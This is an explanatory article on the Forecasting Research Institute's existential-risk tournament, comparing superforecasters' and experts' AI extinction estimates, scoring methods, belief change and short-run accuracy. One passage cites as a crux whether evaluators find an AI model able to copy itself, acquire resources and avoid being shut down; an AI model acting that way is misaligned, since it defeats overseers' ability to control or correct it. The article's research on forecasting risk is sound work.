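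Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite the prizes.

### Why did the best scorers see less risk?

Hadshar found that superforecasters and experts who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The table compares the top fifth of reciprocal scorers in each group with the whole group, using median AI forecasts for 2100.

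| Group | Catastrophe, top fifth | Catastrophe, all | Extinction, top fifth | Extinction, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.82% | 2.13% | 0.088% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 3% | 12% | 0.24% | 3% |

If people who are better at predicting other people are also better at predicting the world, these figures are a reason to favour the lower estimates. Hadshar cites evidence of this link for short-range questions, but nobody has shown that it holds over decades. The samples are also tiny. The top fifth contained 16 superforecasters and 5 AI experts, so the expert figure of 0.24% is the median of five answers.

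Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know each other's habits, as they form a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts together. That would explain their higher scores even if they are no better than experts at judging AI.

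It would not explain why low estimates went with high scores among the experts too. One possible reason is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found in their 2025 article that people who were very worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. These people's own forecasts were particularly extreme for the long run but not for the short run, so the researchers suspect that they look for confirming evidence when the result is unlikely to embarrass them.

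The scoring scale could add to the effect. Suppose one participant puts AI extinction at 0% and another at 20%, and each assumes that both groups agree with them. The groups' true medians were 0.38% and 3%. If errors are squared in percentage points, the sceptic's total is 0.38² + 3² = 9.1, while the worried participant's is 19.62² + 17² = 674. Both made the same mistake about other people, but the sceptic's error is smaller because the true medians are close to zero. If FRI scored predictions in this way, some of the link between low estimates and good scores would arise automatically, even if the worried participant were right about AI.

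The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. These short-run results give little reason to think that the superforecasters' lead reflects better judgement.

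## What did the 2023 report find, and how has it held up?

The median expert in the tournament put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI asked for these totals directly rather than adding up the separate risks. The table gives the median estimates of extinction by cause. The expert figures for AI, nuclear war and pathogens come from specialists in each field.

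| Extinction by 2100 from | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 6 |
| Asteroids and other natural disasters | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The pathogen figures come from the surveys, and only 7 biorisk experts contributed to the 1%, so the hundredfold gap is much less reliable than the others. In the 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger gave the AI medians correctly but later quoted them as 6% and 1%, which are the totals for all causes.

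FRI concluded that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Measured in percentage points, this is true of the human-made risks in the table, though the groups were even closer on natural pathogens and other natural disasters. Measured as ratios, the gaps for AI and nuclear war are almost the same. Karger thinks ratios matter more in a cost-benefit calculation, where a tenfold difference in probability becomes a tenfold difference in expected damage. Percentage points matter more to someone who wants to keep a risk below, say, 5%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses both groups' biological forecasts to ask whether faster science is worth the danger, and Rodriguez noted that the results differ greatly depending on which group one believes.

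Superforecasters ranked the risks of catastrophe differently from the risks of extinction. Hadshar gives their medians for catastrophe as 4% for nuclear war and 2.13% for AI, while AI experts put an AI catastrophe at 12%. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to cause extinction. For nuclear war, the result is about 2% for superforecasters. For AI, it is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. The groups therefore disagreed more about whether an AI catastrophe would happen than about whether it would cause extinction.

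Both groups expected AI to keep advancing. Karger said that the experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. The two groups differed more about the consequences of AI. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance.

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%. Without it, the same people put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.225% and 2% respectively. The gap between the groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so different expectations about when such AI will arrive can explain only part of it. The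 comparison is loose, because the survey question did not define extinction or require AI to be the cause.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Karger suggested that they may share a belief that the world is fragile, or expect AI to make the other dangers worse. Some participants may also be too pessimistic and others too optimistic, and he doubts that anyone can tell these explanations apart. Experts agreed with superforecasters about natural disasters, which have a long historical record, so their estimates were not higher for every risk. But because the estimates are correlated, a participant's high estimate for nuclear war lends little independent support to the same person's high estimate for AI.

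When FRI asked the two groups to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share in only one case, when the survey after the tournament asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on these risks.

### Medians and their margins of error

The report uses medians, which keep a few extreme answers from dominating the result. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the AI extinction question, a single answer of 90% would hardly move the median but would add about one percentage point to the mean, an increase more than twice the group's actual median. A geometric mean, a common choice for numbers that span many orders of magnitude, is zero if anyone answers 0%. The drawback of a median is that it doesn't reflect how high the highest forecasts are. If the ten most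 alarmed superforecasters all raised their forecasts from 5% to 50%, the median would not change.

FRI calculates a 95% confidence interval for each median by bootstrapping. A computer draws many samples from the real answers, each the same size as the original group and with repeats allowed, and finds the median of each sample. The interval contains the middle 95% of those medians. It estimates how much the median might have changed if FRI had recruited other people of the same kind, but it doesn't include each forecaster's own uncertainty. If every superforecaster had answered 1% while thinking the truth could be anything from 0.001% to 20%, the interval would have had no width.

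Readers can easily mistake these intervals for uncertainty about the risk itself. One commenter on FRI's announcement was surprised that the superforecasters' upper bound for extinction from any cause was only about twice their lower bound. Another suggested that rounding was partly responsible. Many people choose the same round numbers, so resampling the forecasts keeps producing the same median.

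Two reviewers for The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, criticised the report's statistics in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. According to *Deep Analysis*, their main complaints were that the intervals did not capture uncertainty properly, that FRI had not estimated dependence or performed statistical inference, and that its methods of combining forecasts were inappropriate.

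The complaint about dependence matters because team-mates influence one another. If each team has m members whose answers have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula in survey research multiplies the variance of the overall average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 12 members and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so the confidence interval should be about 1.45 times as wide. Medians behave similarly. A correction of that size would not close an eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts, but it could easily make smaller differences uncertain.

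The criticism of the aggregation is harder to settle. The median is a sensible measure of what a typical participant believed, but someone who wants the best single estimate of the risk might reasonably give the alarmed minority more weight, which would raise the estimate.

Karger and four co-authors kept the medians and bootstrapped intervals in the 2025 journal article. They added a package of data and code, a comparison with the Delphi method and some second thoughts about the design. They also cut the discussion of dropouts to a footnote and left out most of the 2023 report's discussion of asking people for very small probabilities. The reviewers had asked whether FRI had adequately accounted for bias from dropouts, and the article contains no formal analysis of it. FRI has the first forecasts of both the people who left and the people who stayed, so it could compare them. The authors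 did not reply to the evaluations in writing.

### How little did opinions move?

The organisers had expected debate to bring forecasters' views closer together. Morris writes in a post on FRI's future plans that participants disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the start. Karger (2023) described the tournament's overall result in *Forecasting existential risks* as "minimal convergence of beliefs".

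The experts' median forecast of the risk of extinction from AI halved, from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell by more.

Karger told Rodriguez that the change has a p-value below 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a shift this large less than 5% of the time. He warned against relying on this calculation because it treats the forecasts as independent. He also thought that news might have reassured the experts, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time. He saw some convergence in forecasts of extinction from AI by 2050 and of extinction from any cause, but he concluded that persuasion "was largely a wash" overall.

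### Why did so few people change their minds?

FRI found that few minds changed even among the most active participants, which suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem. Fatigue and weak engagement may still have contributed, since participants complained about silent team-mates and hasty notes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* puts the typical effort at dozens of hours. Even 50 hours, spread evenly over 59 questions, would leave about 51 minutes for each, including the time spent reading other people's arguments.

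Another possibility is that people felt committed to forecasts their team-mates had already seen. In passages that *Deep Analysis* quotes from the journal article, Karger and his co-authors argue that people change their minds more easily in private, when they don't risk looking weak or confused. They concede that their decision not to guarantee anonymity "may have been a mistake" and suggest anonymous judgements at all four stages next time. A participant who commented on FRI's announcement also blamed strong team identities for "tribal stubbornness". Both explanations are plausible, but FRI had no fully anonymous comparison group, so there is no direct evidence for either.

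Karger and colleagues think the search for confirming evidence also explains the stalemate. They would find the stalemate puzzling if participants were Bayesians, who revise their probabilities methodically as evidence comes in. They support their explanation by noting that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run.

That pattern fits the theory but would also appear if those participants were reasoning well. Someone who thinks AI will stay fairly harmless for decades and then become very dangerous should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Bayesians could also have reached a stalemate. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely to appear in a world heading for AI extinction as in one that isn't. Participants who already knew the main arguments in June 2022 may not have seen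 evidence that strong in a forum thread. But a good Bayesian would still give some weight to disagreement among well-informed people, and most participants seem to have given it very little.

### A longer argument with fewer people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether weak engagement explained the disagreement by bringing together 22 people to debate only AI. FRI calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned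 participant spent 31.

Participants forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Debate may not have caused even these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had received from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

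Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. FRI calls the results "moderate evidence against" the idea that people disagreed because they hadn't engaged or understood each other, while Karger said in the interview that the idea could be rejected. FRI's more cautious wording is easier to defend, because it had picked people who disagreed strongly, and they may be the hardest to persuade. A less committed XPT participant might still have responded to a proper conversation. But the experiment makes it hard to believe that a few more hours per question would have produced agreement in the XPT.

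FRI also asked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

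The expected effect is so small because sceptics thought this finding was very unlikely. Karger said that they gave it about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't happen, they would only have to lower their estimate to about 0.09% to be consistent, since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is roughly 0.1%.

The two sides differed less about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). The concerned group saw a 40% chance of a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. That set included very low human well-being as well as extinction, so the agreement is partly due to the broader question. However, the concerned group's median date for AI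 replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on their continents. FRI thinks these differences in worldview explain much of the disagreement. They would also help explain why XPT participants who were more worried about one risk tended to be more worried about others.

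### The first 38 answers

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a study of how well participants had forecast the 38 questions with known outcomes. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles in a normal distribution. This difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and domain experts had nearly identical scores.

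The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did much better than the public, and individual superforecasters and experts beat neither rule. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules. Predicting no change would also be correct about human extinction for as long as extinction had not happened.

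The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because people's errors partly cancelled out. The medians may also have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, though the evidence is weak, and they were no more accurate than assuming that past trends would continue. These results give some support to the 2023 report's use of medians, but a median can't correct a mistake that most people share.

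Almost everyone made this kind of mistake about AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
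| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were surprised too, but they gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The two groups disagreed most about the risk of extinction from AI, and the experts, who were more worried, had the better short-run record on AI. This is modest evidence for their view. But all four results depended on the same rapid progress in AI, so they are closer to one test than to four, and someone can predict a high score in mathematics without knowing whether AI will kill people.

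In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In these examples, as with AI, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, but here that made them less accurate. The two groups' overall scores may therefore be nearly equal because opposite errors in different fields offset each other.

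FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was significant. Karger had predicted an unclear result a year earlier. FRI had found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. If two people make the same forecasts for 2024, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about 2100.

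FRI's summary does not report whether people with high reciprocal scores were also more accurate on the 38 questions. FRI has the data to make this comparison, which would help readers decide how much weight to give the best reciprocal scorers' low estimates of risk.
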